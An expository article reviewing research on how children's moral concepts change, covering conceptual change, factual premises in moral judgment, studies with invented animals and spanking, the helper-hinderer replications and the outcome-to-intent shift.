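# How children's moral concepts change, and which values stay fixed

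## What counts as a change in a moral concept

Moral development is the branch of psychology that studies how people form views about how they ought to treat each other, and how those views change over a lifetime. The changes are large. For example, most infants who hit, bite and kick their caregivers grow into children who condemn violence (Dahl and Srinivasan, 2026, *Moral Development*, Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science).

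A four-year-old and a ten-year-old often disagree about whether somebody did something wrong, and in many of these cases they still share the same values. Both may want people not to get hurt, for example, but the older child may know something the younger one doesn't, or may mean something different by "hurt" or "fair". The most useful tools for telling apart differences in values, knowledge and meaning come from research on how children understand living things and lumps of metal.

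### Learning a fact and changing a concept

Concepts, such as animal, weight and alive, are the units people think with, and each corresponds roughly to one word. Most learning leaves them unchanged. A child who hears that crickets have ears on their legs gains a new belief, but she builds it from concepts she already had. In conceptual change, which is harder, the concepts themselves reorganize. Much of the modern account comes from the developmental psychologist Susan Carey, who took the idea from the history of science. Carey (2000), in *Science Education as Conceptual Change*, uses the example of preschoolers who insist that cars are alive. She thinks these children probably have a different concept of life, under which their claim is true, rather than the adult concept and a mistaken belief about cars.

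Concepts can change in several ways. In differentiation, one concept splits into two or more that the thinker did not previously tell apart. A preschooler's "not alive", for example, does not distinguish between dead, inanimate, unreal and nonexistent. In merging, which Carey calls coalescence, separate concepts become one, as when children group animals and plants together as living things. A concept can also extend to cases that used to fall outside it, as when a child comes to count the sun as a star and the earth as a planet. By contrast, somebody who learns that one more creature is a mammal has extended "mammal" only trivially. It seems right to call an extension conceptual change only when the grounds for belonging change too, and a child who counts the earth as a planet does have to think of it as a different sort of thing.

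Differentiation also requires the parent concept to drop out of use. Carey (2011), in *Précis of The Origin of Concepts*, adds that the parent concept no longer even makes sense from the later point of view. A child who learns "spaniel" and "poodle" has only added subcategories, because the child still has the concept "dog".

Weight and density are an example. Weight is how heavy a thing is altogether, and density is how heavy it is for its size. Smith, Carey and Wiser (1985), in *On differentiation*, gave 78 children aged 3 to 9 a series of tasks to find out whether young children have both concepts, only one, or a blend of the two. The Swiss psychologists Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder were wrong to write that young children fuse weight with size. When children held a cube and predicted whether it would fit into a box, they made 11 errors in 624 answers.

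The experiment tested whether children distinguish weight from density. The experimenters taught each child to sort pieces of metal into a "steel family" and an "aluminium family", starting with pairs of equal size, in which the steel piece was always heavier. They then gave the child ten new pieces, one at a time, covered in yellow paper so that the child could judge them only by heft and size. The smallest steel piece weighed 72 grams and the largest aluminium piece 300, so a child who went by weight alone would put some pieces in the wrong family. Among both three-year-olds and four-year-olds, 61% sorted in a way that fitted weight alone. Half of the five-year-olds and 58% of the six- and seven-year-olds placed some pieces by weight and others by weight for size, and no single cut-off between heavy and light could account for their choices. Half of the eight- and nine-year-olds sorted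 by density.

The muddled group in the middle matters most, because a child who always goes by weight may simply lack a concept of density rather than have one that fuses the two. According to Smith and colleagues, a child with a fused concept should apply both components to the same problem unsystematically, never keep each to its proper use, and have no beliefs about how the two are related. No single task can establish all three.

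The muddle may just mean that these children had both concepts and found the comparison hard. Some of the data fit this reading. When the experimenters presented the tricky pieces in pairs and asked which one was steel, the error rate nearly doubled, although the pieces were the same. The muddled sorters also did better on a tricky piece if they had recently handled a piece of the other metal of about the same size. And the groups were small, with twelve children in each of the two oldest. But Carey reports two findings that count against this reading. A child's answers are consistent across very different tasks, whether the child is sorting things into matter and non-matter, putting objects in order or measuring them. Many children are also confident that a small piece of Styrofoam weighs nothing at all, a belief that trouble with comparing would not produce.

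People can also learn many facts without their concepts changing. Carey (2022), in *Becoming a Cognitive Scientist*, describes ten adults with Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition that lowers IQ but leaves language fairly intact. Their vocabulary and factual knowledge about animals were about as good as those of ordinary thirteen-year-olds, but on tasks about what it is to be alive or dead, they answered like four-year-olds. In a later training study, children with larger vocabularies were better at learning fun facts (such as that octopus blood is blue), while children who were better at holding back a first response and switching between rules made more progress toward the adult concept of life.

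According to Carey, a young child's concept of "dead" blends asleep, inactive, absent and nonexistent. Moral rules depend on concepts like this one, so a young child may agree that killing is wrong but mean something an adult would barely recognize.

### Commitment, premise and verdict

A judgment about an act usually rests on at least an evaluative commitment and a factual premise. An evaluative commitment is something the person holds to be good, bad, required or forbidden. A factual premise, which psychologists also call an informational assumption, is a belief about the world that connects the commitment to the act. For example, someone who holds that hurting people without cause is wrong, and believes that an act hurts someone without cause, would conclude that the act is wrong.

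Suppose a five-year-old girl sees nothing wrong with calling a small boy in her class "Shrimp", but at eight she thinks it is wrong. Here are four ways her view might have changed.

1. She has found something out. The boy laughs along in class, so she used to believe he liked the name. Now she knows that he cries about it at home.
2. Her concept of hurting has changed. She knew all along that the name made him sad, but "hurting" used to mean bruises and scraped knees, and sadness was a different matter.
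3. She weighs things differently. She always knew that the name hurt him and always thought that this counted against it. She also thought that making her friends laugh counted in its favour, and the laugh used to win.
4. She has a new commitment. At five, the feelings of children outside her own circle counted for nothing with her, and now they do.

Her verdict changes in the same way in every story. She gains a new value only in the last story, and in the first her values do not change at all.

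A changed premise is the easiest of these to test for. A researcher can tell the five-year-old that the boy cries at home. If she then says that the name is wrong, her earlier verdict depended on not knowing that fact. The researcher can also run the test in reverse, by asking the eight-year-old to suppose that the boy really loves the name and seeing whether she withdraws her objection.

If the concept has changed, the five-year-old who learns that the boy is sad will accept this but still deny that anybody has hurt him. She should consistently do the same for insults, broken promises and being left out of games. As she moves towards the adult concept, we would also expect some of the unsystematic mixing found with the steel and aluminium.

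To detect a difference in weighting, an experiment has to vary the considerations separately and measure how much each one affects the judgment. Dixon and Moore (1990), in *The Development of Perspective Taking*, used stories about a boy who empties out his toy box. His intention was good, neutral or bad; the result was good (he finds some money) or bad (he breaks a lamp); and his mother knew both the intention and the result or only one of them. Preschoolers, second graders and fifth graders rated the boy on a row of nine faces, first for themselves and then as his mother would. When the mother didn't know the intention or the result, a child's rating for her should have left it out. When she knew both, any difference in how much each affected the two ratings had to come from how the child thought she used the facts. The most skilled group, 17 children, left out what the mother couldn't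 know and expected her to put more weight on the result and less on the intention than they did themselves.

That study is about guesses at another person's judgment, so it is not evidence of moral change, but the same design could compare one child at two ages. Dixon and Moore acknowledge that it cannot separate how much weight a child gives intentions in general from how bad she thinks a particular intention is.

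A changed commitment is the hardest change to establish, because the evidence for it is mostly that other explanations have failed. A researcher would have to show that the five-year-old accepts that the boy cries, agrees that this counts as being hurt, sees no good reason to use the name, and still does not care. Few experiments rule out so many explanations at once, so claims that a child's basic values have changed deserve more suspicion than claims that she has learned something.

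Two things complicate the scheme. First, a child may have the right commitment, concept and facts and still be unable to put them together. In *The development of intent-based moral judgment*, Cushman, Sheketoff and colleagues (2013) ask whether a well-known shift in moral judgment reorganizes the child's moral concepts, or whether abilities outside morality, such as reading other people's minds and controlling one's own attention, grow until the child can express a judgment that was always available. Second, premises sometimes change after the conclusion does. Rottman and Young, in *Mechanisms of Moral Development*, cite work by Liu and Ditto in which people who came to think capital punishment was wrong then became more likely to believe that it fails to deter crime. Similarly, a girl who has already turned against the nickname may find it easier to notice that the boy is unhappy, so it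 helps to know which change happened first.

Some philosophers would object to the division into commitments and premises. Hilary Putnam argued that facts and values are entangled in a word like "cruel", which both describes an act and condemns it, so that nobody could work out which acts it covers without sharing some of the outlook behind it. "Hurt", "fair" and "naughty" may well be words of this kind. The division is a practical tool, then, and is most useful where a child and an experimenter can agree on a description of what happened before they argue about whether it was wrong.

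### The stage theories and their rivals

The classic theories of moral development describe changes in children's moral concepts. Piaget, in *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), described two broad stages. In the earlier, heteronomous stage, children understand right and wrong as a matter of authority. Cushman and colleagues illustrate it with a child who thinks stealing is wrong "because my daddy says so". In the later, autonomous stage, children see rules as standards that people agree on together, so they think stealing is wrong because they wouldn't want others to steal from them. Killen and Smetana (2015), in *Origins and Development of Morality*, say that Piaget's autonomous stage begins at eight to ten years. They also stress how radical it was for Piaget to claim that children learn fairness by quarrelling and bargaining with other children, who are their equals, and that parents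 tend to hinder this learning because they have all the power.

The American psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg extended this theory. The entry on morality in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes three levels in his account: preconventional, where reward and punishment determine what is right; conventional, where rules imposed from outside do; and postconventional, where a person's own moral reasoning does. On either theory, a young child uses "wrong" to mean "forbidden" or "punished". If that is correct, when she says hitting is wrong, she is reporting what adults allow, not expressing a commitment about hurting people. Growing up would then mean replacing one concept of wrongness with another, and it would make little sense to ask which moral value had stayed fixed.

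Piaget and Kohlberg thought that the later concept fully replaced the earlier one, but the evidence is against this. Cushman and colleagues cite studies in which three-year-olds take intentions into account when the stories are simple enough, contrary to what Piaget's stories about accidents had suggested. They also cite studies in which adults still judge partly by outcomes. Elliot Turiel, who started from Piaget and Kohlberg's work, objected that even small children separate moral wrongs from breaches of convention. Forbes, Kaufman and Killen (2024), in *Development of Moral Cognition*, add that both theories rested on narrow samples.

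Piaget and Kohlberg also tied moral change to a general growth in abstract thinking. But people can change their concepts without becoming better reasoners overall. Carey remarks that nobody believes Lavoisier, the chemist who overthrew the old theory of burning, was better at logic than Priestley, who kept to it. Still, she partly agrees with Piaget, since the growing mental control that helps children reach the adult concept of life is a general ability.

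Three competing families of theory explain where moral views come from. Constructivists, who follow Piaget, hold that children work out moral concepts from their own dealings with others. A child who sees often enough that hitting makes people cry, for example, concludes that hitting is wrong. Social-learning theorists hold that children learn more from parents and other models. Albert Bandura's experiments of the 1960s, in which a child had to leave a toy alone while the adult was out of the room, belong to this tradition. Nativists hold that some moral sense exists before either kind of experience. Their best-known evidence, which Forbes and colleagues review, comes from infants of six and ten months who watched one puppet help another and a third hinder it, and then mostly reached for the helper. Researchers dispute whether that preference is a moral judgment and, more recently, whether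 the finding replicates.

Much of the argument concerns wrongs without victims. Rottman and Young, who favour a nativist account, point out that children cannot discover a religious or sexual taboo by seeing a victim cry, because there is no victim, so they have to learn it from other people. They compare the moral mind to a tongue, born with a limited set of taste receptors whose sensitivity a culture can raise or lower. Constructivists can fairly reply that children often grow up to reject their parents' moral beliefs, which would be puzzling if they were born with their values or copied them from their parents. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry, nativist and socialization theories have not usually tried to explain this disagreement between generations.

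Dahl and Srinivasan name three sources of moral change after the preschool years. Children acquire new concerns, moral and otherwise, such as concerns with political rights or with what God commands. They also get better at coordinating conflicting concerns, so they more readily accept that an unequal division is sometimes all right, or that one may sometimes decline to help a person in need. Finally, they gain knowledge that lets them apply their concerns in new ways. For example, young people who learn how a society's institutions produce inequality tend to support redistribution more.

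These correspond fairly well to the ways the girl might have turned against the nickname. New concerns are new commitments, coordination is largely a matter of weighting, and new knowledge supplies new premises. The list has no separate entry for a changed concept. The adults with Williams syndrome are a reason not to count a changed concept as new knowledge, since they had the knowledge but lacked the concept.

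## Judging harm when the facts are different

A child who says that hitting is wrong may mean one of two things. She may object to the pain, in which case "hitting is wrong" is a verdict that follows from a commitment against hurting people and the premise that hitting hurts. Or she may object to hitting itself, as some children object to shoes on the bed, in which case the rule against hitting is the commitment. Questions about ordinary punches can't show which she means, because ordinary punches hurt and she would call them wrong either way.

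### An animal that likes being hit

Zelazo, Helwig and Lau (1996), in *Intention, Act, and Outcome in Behavioral Prediction and Moral Judgment*, avoided this problem by changing the facts. They told stories about an invented pet, a "dax", to 72 children aged 3, 4 and 5 and to 24 undergraduates. Some participants heard about an ordinary dax, which likes being stroked and suffers when hit, while others heard about a backwards dax, which likes being hit and suffers when stroked. Psychologists call the backwards version a noncanonical condition, because a familiar act has the opposite of its usual effect. The two kinds of objection lead to different answers only in this condition.

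| What happens | A child who objects to hitting | A child who objects to hurting |
|---|---|---|
| Someone hits an ordinary dax, and it suffers | Wrong | Wrong |
| Someone strokes an ordinary dax, and it is happy | Fine | Fine |
| Someone hits a backwards dax, and it is happy | Wrong | Fine |
| Someone strokes a backwards dax, and it suffers | Fine | Wrong |

The stories also varied what the person meant to do. In one, a girl wants to stroke the dax but hits it by accident. An accident like this separates her intention from the result, but hitting an ordinary dax still hurts it.

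After each story the experimenters asked whether the act was okay ("Is it okay for her to hit the dax?"), how good or bad it was, and whether the girl should get in trouble. Most participants of every age judged whether the act was okay by its outcome alone. *The influence of intention, outcome and question-wording* (Nobes, Panagiotaki and Bartholomew, 2016) reports that 80.7% of children and 75% of adults did so for the ordinary dax, and that the figures for the noncanonical condition were similar. Most children in the noncanonical condition therefore objected to hurting but accepted hitting when it did no harm.

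The question even named the blow, so a child with a flat rule against hitting had every invitation to say no. (Nobes and colleagues object that this wording hides how much children care about intentions, but that leaves the contrast between hitting and hurting mostly alone.)

The experimenters also asked participants to predict what the person in the story would do, given what she wanted, and three-year-olds did poorly. For example, a girl who wants to make a backwards dax happy should hit it. To predict this, a child has to start from the girl's wish and apply a rule that contradicts what the child knows about hitting. Judging the act is easier because the story tells the child how the dax ended up feeling. So a three-year-old can accept an act that looks harmful when nobody suffers, but it isn't clear that she could have worked out for herself that nobody would suffer.

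The result is awkward for Piaget's claim that young children understand wrongness as whatever adults forbid. Adults forbid hitting and rarely make an exception for animals that like it, so a child who understood wrongness only in this way should still condemn hitting them. A defender of Piaget could reply that adults also forbid hurting, and that the child is applying that rule instead. This reply seems fair, since the experiment shows what the children objected to but not why.

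An invented animal can also lead children to treat a story as make-believe, where they know odd things happen. *Children's Judgments of Psychological Harm in Normal and Noncanonical Situations* (Helwig, Zelazo and Wilson, 2001) used the same design with human victims, and replaced pain with fear and embarrassment. The 92 participants were three-, five- and seven-year-olds and adults. In one of the ordinary stories, a boy means to give his friend a puppy but hands him a tarantula by mistake, and the friend is scared. In a noncanonical story, the puppy scares the friend instead. Participants of all ages thought it wrong to frighten or embarrass someone who didn't want it, even when hardly anybody else would have minded. In the ordinary animal stories, 68.7% of the children and 92% of the adults judged whether the act was okay by its outcome alone, and Nobes and colleagues again describe the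 noncanonical figures as similar.

The puppy case is better evidence than the dax case in one way. A child who excuses a harmless blow might just have a weak rule against hitting. But nobody teaches children a rule against giving puppies, so a child who says the gift is wrong must be basing her judgment on the friend's fear.

Other studies make young children look less capable than this. Jambon and Smetana (2014), in *Moral Complexity in Middle Childhood*, review work in which children under seven or eight often tolerated acts that caused emotional distress more readily than acts that caused physical pain. *Children's Judgments about Psychological Harm in Social Context*, for instance, placed name-calling in a game and found that judgments differed with age among 72 children between 6 and 11. According to Jambon and Smetana, the stories in this earlier work left children to infer what the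 characters felt and wanted. If that is why younger children were more tolerant, then age may improve children's ability to recognize emotional harm more than it increases their readiness to condemn it.

Harm is even harder to spot when the victim doesn't complain. For *When Victims Don't Cry*, Shaw and Wainryb interviewed 120 participants aged 5 to 16 about a child who makes an unfair demand of another child, who then resists, gives in or finds a way round it. In general, the five-year-olds approved of giving in and disapproved of resisting, while participants aged seven and older took the opposite view. The youngest may have taken the lack of protest as a sign that nothing was wrong, or they may simply have preferred that nobody make a fuss. *A social cognitive developmental perspective on moral judgment* (Heiphetz and Young, 2013) reviews evidence that signs of distress can prompt moral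 judgments, but that people also make such judgments without them.

### When people disagree about the facts

Outside the laboratory, people disagree about what hitting does. Some parents believe that a smack teaches a child to behave, and others believe that it teaches nothing. Turiel's *The Culture of Morality* (2002) describes a 1991 study that the psychologist Cecilia Wainryb built around this disagreement.

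Wainryb asked children, adolescents and young adults to judge two stories about a father who spanks his son. In one the father is tired and frustrated, and in the other the boy has misbehaved. Wainryb described the boy's pain as the same in both. Every participant condemned the frustrated father, saying it is unfair and wrong to inflict pain on a child. They disagreed about the father who was punishing misbehaviour. Those who approved believed that children learn from pain and that parents sometimes need to spank. Most of those who disapproved believed that spanking doesn't work, and some weren't sure.

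Wainryb then asked participants who thought spanking was useless to imagine proof that it worked, and those who thought it was useful to imagine proof that it didn't. Most said their judgment would change. The case of the girl and the nickname needed this kind of two-way test.

Turiel explains the result with an idea from the social psychologist Solomon Asch, who argued that people who seem to disagree about something are often judging different things. Asch called what a person is actually judging the "object of judgment". For example, two people who both disapprove of useless pain can still disagree about spanking, because one is judging pain that he thinks helps a boy learn and the other is judging pain that he thinks does the boy no good.

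Spanking differs from the dax case because it still hurts the child. The dax's unusual nature removes the pain, whereas believing that spanking works only gives a person a reason to accept it. Her judgment therefore depends both on whether she believes spanking works and on how she weighs the lesson against the pain. She could accept that it works and still think it wrong, without being mistaken about the facts.

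People can also take into account beliefs they don't share when they judge an act. In later studies, Wainryb and her colleagues described practices in other cultures to participants. In one culture, parents beat misbehaving children because people there believe that evil spirits have possessed the children and that only a beating can drive the spirits out. In another, people simply think parents may hit their children if they wish. Participants found the beating more acceptable when it was based on the belief about spirits, although they thought the belief was false.

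In *Young Children's Evaluations of Acts Based on Beliefs Different from Their Own*, Wainryb and Ford (1998) studied 60 children, 20 each at ages 3, 5 and 7. The children judged people whose harmful or unfair acts were based on a factual belief the child shared, a factual belief the child did not share, or a moral belief the child did not share. In one example from the study, described by Jambon and Smetana, a teacher gives more food to girls than to boys because she thinks girls need more. The five- and seven-year-olds were more lenient when they did not share the person's factual belief than when they did not share the person's moral belief. The three-year-olds also took factual beliefs into account, but did not show this difference. Jambon and Smetana attribute the three-year-olds' severity to a failure to grasp that other people may hold beliefs different from their own.

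Even the older children still thought most of these acts wrong, which makes sense because a mistaken belief can excuse the person who holds it without making the act all right. Hitting a dax does no harm if it really likes being hit, but a parent who wrongly believes that beating drives out spirits still hurts the child.

### Abortion and incest

Turiel, Hildebrandt and Wainryb (1991) applied the same idea to the abortion debate in the United States. They questioned adolescents and young adults, including both people who thought abortion was wrong and people who thought it was acceptable. They asked whether the law should forbid abortion, and whether participants would judge it the same way if the law or common practice were different, in their own country or another. For comparison, they asked the same questions about rape and killing an innocent person.

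The two groups did not differ on killing and rape. Almost everyone thought both acts were wrong, wanted them illegal, and thought they would still be wrong where they were legal or common. Those who found abortion acceptable mostly saw it as a personal choice that took no life. People's beliefs about when life begins correlated strongly with their views on abortion. Turiel concludes that both sides hold the same rule against taking a life but disagree about whether abortion breaks it.

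The beliefs were also linked to behavior. In 1982 Judith Smetana studied pregnant women referred to family planning agencies and found that a woman's judgment of abortion, together with her view of when life begins, strongly predicted whether she ended the pregnancy.

But people applied the premise unevenly. Most of those who thought abortion was wrong still thought it should be legal, though nobody thought killing should be legal. Many of them would allow abortion after rape, although they would not allow anyone to kill a born child because its father was a rapist. Many who called abortion a woman's choice thought it was wrong to use it to choose the baby's sex. Turiel reads this as a sign that people are unsure whether a fetus is a life, but some of it may have other causes. For example, a person can object to aborting girls because it treats girls as less valuable, whether or not she thinks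 a fetus is a life.

A bigger difficulty is that "when does life begin?" is not a straightforwardly factual question. Both sides agree that a fetus is alive. They disagree about whether it is already the kind of being that can be wronged, which philosophers call having moral standing, and biological evidence can't settle that. Turiel quotes the Supreme Court justice Harry Blackmun, who held that the point at which a fetus could survive outside the womb "reflects the biological facts" and also marks when one can regard it as having rights. This combines a biological claim with an ethical one, so Putnam's warning about words that describe and evaluate at once seems to apply. The two sides do share a rule against killing and disagree about what it covers, but abortion is a weaker example than spanking of a purely factual disagreement.

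Many people condemn incest even when the story contains no harm. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt told participants about a brother and sister who have loving, consensual and safe sex, and asked why this was wrong. According to *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology*, the experimenter rejected each reason they gave. If a participant worried about deformed children, for instance, the experimenter pointed out that the pair had used contraception. Eventually the participants stopped offering reasons, which psychologists call moral dumbfounding. Haidt took this to mean that their reasons had not produced their judgment.

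If people objected to incest only because of harm, removing the harm from the story should have changed their judgment, as it did with the dax. But it is reasonable to doubt whether Haidt did remove it, and *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* mentions critics who question whether people see sex between siblings as harmless at all. It is much harder to accept a stranger's word that a brother and sister will have no regrets than to accept that an imaginary animal enjoys a slap.

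*Intentionality, Morality, and the Incest Taboo in Madagascar* describes a widespread belief among the Malagasy that incest makes crops fail, canoes overturn at sea and children die, even when the couple don't know they are related. Anyone who believes this has a strong harm-based reason to forbid incest. But the belief could also have developed around an existing prohibition.

### Whether people pick their facts to suit their values

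The same suspicion applies to every premise in these studies. A father who already spanks his children has a motive to believe that spanking works. If he adopted that belief to defend the practice, his informational assumption came after his verdict and doesn't explain it. The work on capital punishment and deterrence described earlier suggests that this happens.

People's attitudes can influence which facts they come to believe, starting with what they choose to read. Scott (2020) had parents go through a simulated web search about discipline. Parents who liked spanking were more likely to pick search terms about its benefits, and then links to sites recommending it. A similar pattern appears in how children interpret each other's actions. Turiel cites research in which children who saw hostility in ambiguous acts were more likely to hit back. Believing that the other child meant harm seems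 to lead to hitting back, but a child who already wants to fight also has a reason to conclude that the other child meant it.

An article in The Psychologist treats harm as largely a matter of perception, and gives the example that debates about abortion depend on whether people think a fetus can feel pain. If harm is this open to interpretation, someone who already finds an act revolting may well see harm in it too.

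Rampy (2015), in *Intuitions or Informational Assumptions?*, directly tested whether assumptions about one's own group and other groups drive moral judgment. In one study, American liberals and conservatives answered a questionnaire about what is relevant to right and wrong while imagining that they were in the United States, in Iran or in no particular country. In the other, adults read about the government of the United States, Iran or an invented country called Kasbara violating the rights of a minority. Rampy reasoned that if assumptions drive judgment, changing the country should change the answers. It made no significant difference, and Rampy concluded that people make the judgment first and the assumptions afterwards. The test seems poor, because a reader who knows that a government is violating people's rights already has the fact that matters, and has little reason to judge it differently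 because of where it happens.

A better test is to give people evidence and see whether they change their minds. Wainryb asked people to imagine proof, and it is easy to say one would respond reasonably to that. Researchers at Southern Methodist University used real findings. They had 118 students without children read a few sentences linking spanking to aggression and delinquency, worse parent-child relations, and a higher risk of abuse (Medical Xpress, 2014). Afterwards, 74.6% thought less favourably of spanking. In a second study, 263 parents read similar statements, and 47% came to approve of it less (UPI, 2014).

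So people do change their judgments when given new facts, but fewer of those with something to defend did so. We would expect this if people's motives make them reluctant to give up some premises, but parents also have their own experience and may reasonably give less weight to a few lines on a screen. The student study is also weaker than it sounds. Its two groups differed in how actively they worked through the material, but both read it, so we can't tell how many students changed their answers merely because they could see which answer the experimenters hoped for.

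The noncanonical experiments are the best evidence against the general suspicion that people fit their factual beliefs to their moral judgments. The experimenter makes up a fact, such as whether a dax likes being hit. The child has no stake in it, takes it on trust, and judges accordingly. Factual premises can therefore drive moral judgments, even in small children. It is much less certain how often they do so in disputes about spanking or abortion, where people choose what to read and have something to lose.

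### Hurting someone to keep them safe

A child who objects to hurting others will eventually meet a case where hurting one person prevents something worse. Jambon and Smetana wrote stories about such cases for 76 children between 5 and 11. In each story, a child sees a friend doing or about to do something dangerous, begs the friend to stop, has no time to fetch help, and then hurts the friend on purpose. One friend, who doesn't know how to climb, is about to go up a ladder to get a ball from a roof. Another is shaking a tree with an inexperienced climber in it. A third is about to push the main character underwater at the deep end of a pool. Half the children heard versions in which the main character hits the friend or causes some other physical hurt, and half heard versions with insults such as name-calling. The friend always runs home crying, and the accident never happens. For comparison,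 every child heard a story about someone who hurts a friend to get a turn on a swing.

The children rated each act from 0 (okay or good) to 2 (very bad). The swing story averaged 1.71 and the protective stories 1.08. Ratings of the swing story did not differ significantly with age, and both five- and eleven-year-olds condemned the act. Ratings of the protective stories fell by about 0.17 with each year of age, or roughly half a point between the ages of six and nine. Ratings of how much punishment the main character deserved followed the same pattern. Six-year-olds already distinguished somewhat between the two kinds of story, and the distinction was much sharper among nine-year-olds.

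The older children seem to have had the same facts as the younger ones but weighed them differently. Before answering, every child had to pass a memory check on what happened, and few children of any age thought the protective characters were trying to hurt their friends. The commitment against hurting friends survived, since eleven-year-olds judged the swing story no more leniently than five-year-olds did.

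The children's explanations complicate this a little. Jambon and Smetana found that only 16% of responses to the protective stories weighed the harm done against the harm prevented, as when one child said that hitting isn't good but is sometimes okay if it stops someone from shaking the tree. Such answers became more common with age when the harm was an insult, but not when it was a blow. Most of the growing leniency must therefore have come from children who didn't explicitly weigh the two harms. Older children mentioned the hurt less often than younger ones in the protective stories but more often in the swing story, so a failure to notice the hurt is unlikely to fully explain why they mentioned it less in the protective stories.

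Part of the change may come from how children imagine the main character's own view. Jambon and Smetana asked children whether the character thought his or her own action was all right. Older children were more likely to say yes. Children who said yes were more forgiving of the protective characters, even after the researchers controlled for age and for whether the child saw a harmful intention, but they were no more forgiving of the character who wanted the swing. This is a correlation, and a child who already approves of the rescue may assume that the rescuer does too.

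Several studies from the 1970s had found little change in children's judgments of well-meant aggression after the first years of school. Jambon and Smetana think the harms in those studies were too slight to give children much to weigh against a good motive. In one study a child throws water over another child to stop a game with matches, and in a second "Jim trips, but does not fall".

### How early the concern with harm appears

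The evidence from the daxes and puppies shows a concern with harm from about the age of three. For years many psychologists believed that this concern began much earlier. Their best-known evidence was an experiment that Kiley Hamlin and colleagues published in 2007. Infants watched a character try to climb a hill while one figure, the helper, pushed it up and another, the hinderer, pushed it down. All 12 of the six-month-olds and 14 of the 16 ten-month-olds reached for the helper.

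In many later studies, infants seemed to prefer characters who divided things fairly over those who didn't, and even to prefer a character who punished a wrongdoer. In 2015, the review *Moral judgment as information processing* presented it as settled that six-month-olds generally dislike those who cause harm.

Other laboratories had trouble replicating the result. In *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) followed the original team's methods closely. They used animations made by Hamlin's laboratory, sent her recordings of their pilot sessions, and began only when she agreed that the procedure was close enough. Of their 32 infants, 16 reached for the helper, compared with 23 of the 32 who had seen the same animations in Hamlin's laboratory. Schlingloff and colleagues also describe a meta-analysis of 26 studies that found an overall preference for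 helpers, but larger effects in work by Hamlin and her collaborators than in work by independent teams. The researchers who conducted it warned that negative results may have gone unpublished.

The largest test was *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (2025). Lucca, Yuen and colleagues, including Hamlin, registered their plan in advance and tested 1,018 infants in 37 laboratories on five continents. Data from 567 infants, aged between five and a half and ten and a half months, were usable. In the original scene, 49.34% chose the helper. In a control scene, where the figures pushed a lifeless object up or down the hill, 55.85% chose the one that pushed it up. Neither percentage differed significantly from chance or from the other.

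The hill experiment therefore no longer counts as evidence that infants are averse to harm, though they may still have the aversion. Lucca and colleagues tested only the hill, and they allow that the preference for helpers may be weaker than the early studies suggested or may develop later. Experiments in which one puppet returns another's ball or helps to open a box have also had mixed results, and they need large replications of their own. Even if infants reliably preferred helpers, they might like helpful company without thinking that anybody did wrong.

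The evidence on children between infancy and age three comes from watching them at home. The psychologist Judy Dunn and her colleagues, whose work Turiel reviews, followed families while the children were between 18 months and 3 years old. Children of this age try to comfort a crying sibling or an upset mother. They also tease, hit, break things and set out to upset people, and they do more of this as they get older. According to some research, the children who seem most sensitive to other people's feelings are also among the most aggressive. Children evidently know what distresses people well before researchers can ask them whether causing distress is wrong. When researchers begin to ask, at three or four, children say that hitting someone or hurting their feelings is wrong because of what it does to the victim.

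## How wrongness comes apart from punishment

A child who objects to hurting people still has to decide how to judge someone who hurts another person by accident, or who tries to hurt someone and fails. Piaget studied this with pairs of stories. In one pair, a child makes a large ink stain by accident and another makes a very small one on purpose. Young children thought the large stain was worse, and older children thought the small one was. In general, most children under about ten thought a well-meaning child who caused a lot of damage was naughtier than an ill-meaning child who caused little. As children grow up, they give more weight to what a person meant to do, relative to what happened. Psychologists call this change the outcome-to-intent shift.

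Piaget's explanation was that young children judge what is wrong by what gets punished, and that bad results most visibly lead to punishment.

Later researchers have found the shift many times, but they disagree about what changes. A child may get better at working out what people intended, which would correct the factual beliefs behind her judgments. She may instead understand intentions all along and gradually give them more weight. Or "wrong" may come to mean something new to her.

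### Adults judge in two ways

Adults still judge partly by results. Cushman and colleagues give the example of two nannies who each thoughtlessly leave a baby in a locked car on a hot day while they shop. The first car's vents happen to stay open and the baby is fine, but the second car's vents close automatically and the baby dies. People tend to think both nannies acted equally wrongly, but want to punish the second much more harshly. Philosophers call this the problem of moral luck. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, review research that also finds that judgments of wrongness depend mainly on what a person wanted and believed, while judgments of blame and punishment also depend on the harm.

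The psychologist Fiery Cushman explains this with a two-process account. One process operates only when harm has occurred, and it identifies who caused the harm. The other examines the person's state of mind, especially any intention to do harm. Adults judge wrongness almost entirely by the person's state of mind, but they use both processes to decide on punishment.

Some of the evidence for two processes comes from an odd finding. Suppose a man shoots at someone and misses, and lightning then kills the intended victim. People punish the shooter less than they would if the victim had survived. This is hard to explain if people simply combine what he intended with what he caused. On the two-process account, the death makes people look for its cause, and they find the lightning, so they blame the shooter less even though his intention was just as bad.

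### The museum experiment

Cushman and colleagues wanted to know whether the outcome-to-intent shift consists of children acquiring this adult arrangement. (One of the colleagues was Susan Carey, whose work on weight and density supplied the idea of differentiation.) They tested 293 children aged 4 to 8 at the Museum of Science in Boston. Each child heard one story about an accident and another about a failed attempt. For example, a boy throws a ball towards the box where it belongs, but it breaks his mother's mirror. In the matching story, a boy throws a ball at the mirror to break it, but it lands in the box. Other children heard about an apple that rolls into or out of a shopping basket, a boy who trips and either knocks someone over or doesn't, or a tin of paint that spills or stays shut.

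After each story, the experimenters checked that the child knew what the character had wanted and what had actually happened. The child then answered yes or no to whether the character should be punished and whether he was "a bad, naughty boy". The order of these two questions varied from child to child. Each child's very first answer gives the cleanest figures, since no earlier question could have influenced it.

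| Story | Children who called the character naughty | Children who wanted the character punished |
|---|---|---|
| Harm by accident | 34% | 53% |
| Failed attempt to harm | 77% | 56% |

Overall, the children judged much as adults do. They were more likely to want to punish the boy who broke the mirror by accident than to call him naughty, and the reverse was true of the boy who missed.

To see how this pattern develops, the researchers added the difference between the two judgments for accidents to the difference for failed attempts (19 + 21 = 40 points in the table). This combined gap was absent at age 4, then rose from 26 points at age 5 to 36 at age 6, 42 at age 7 and 46 at age 8.

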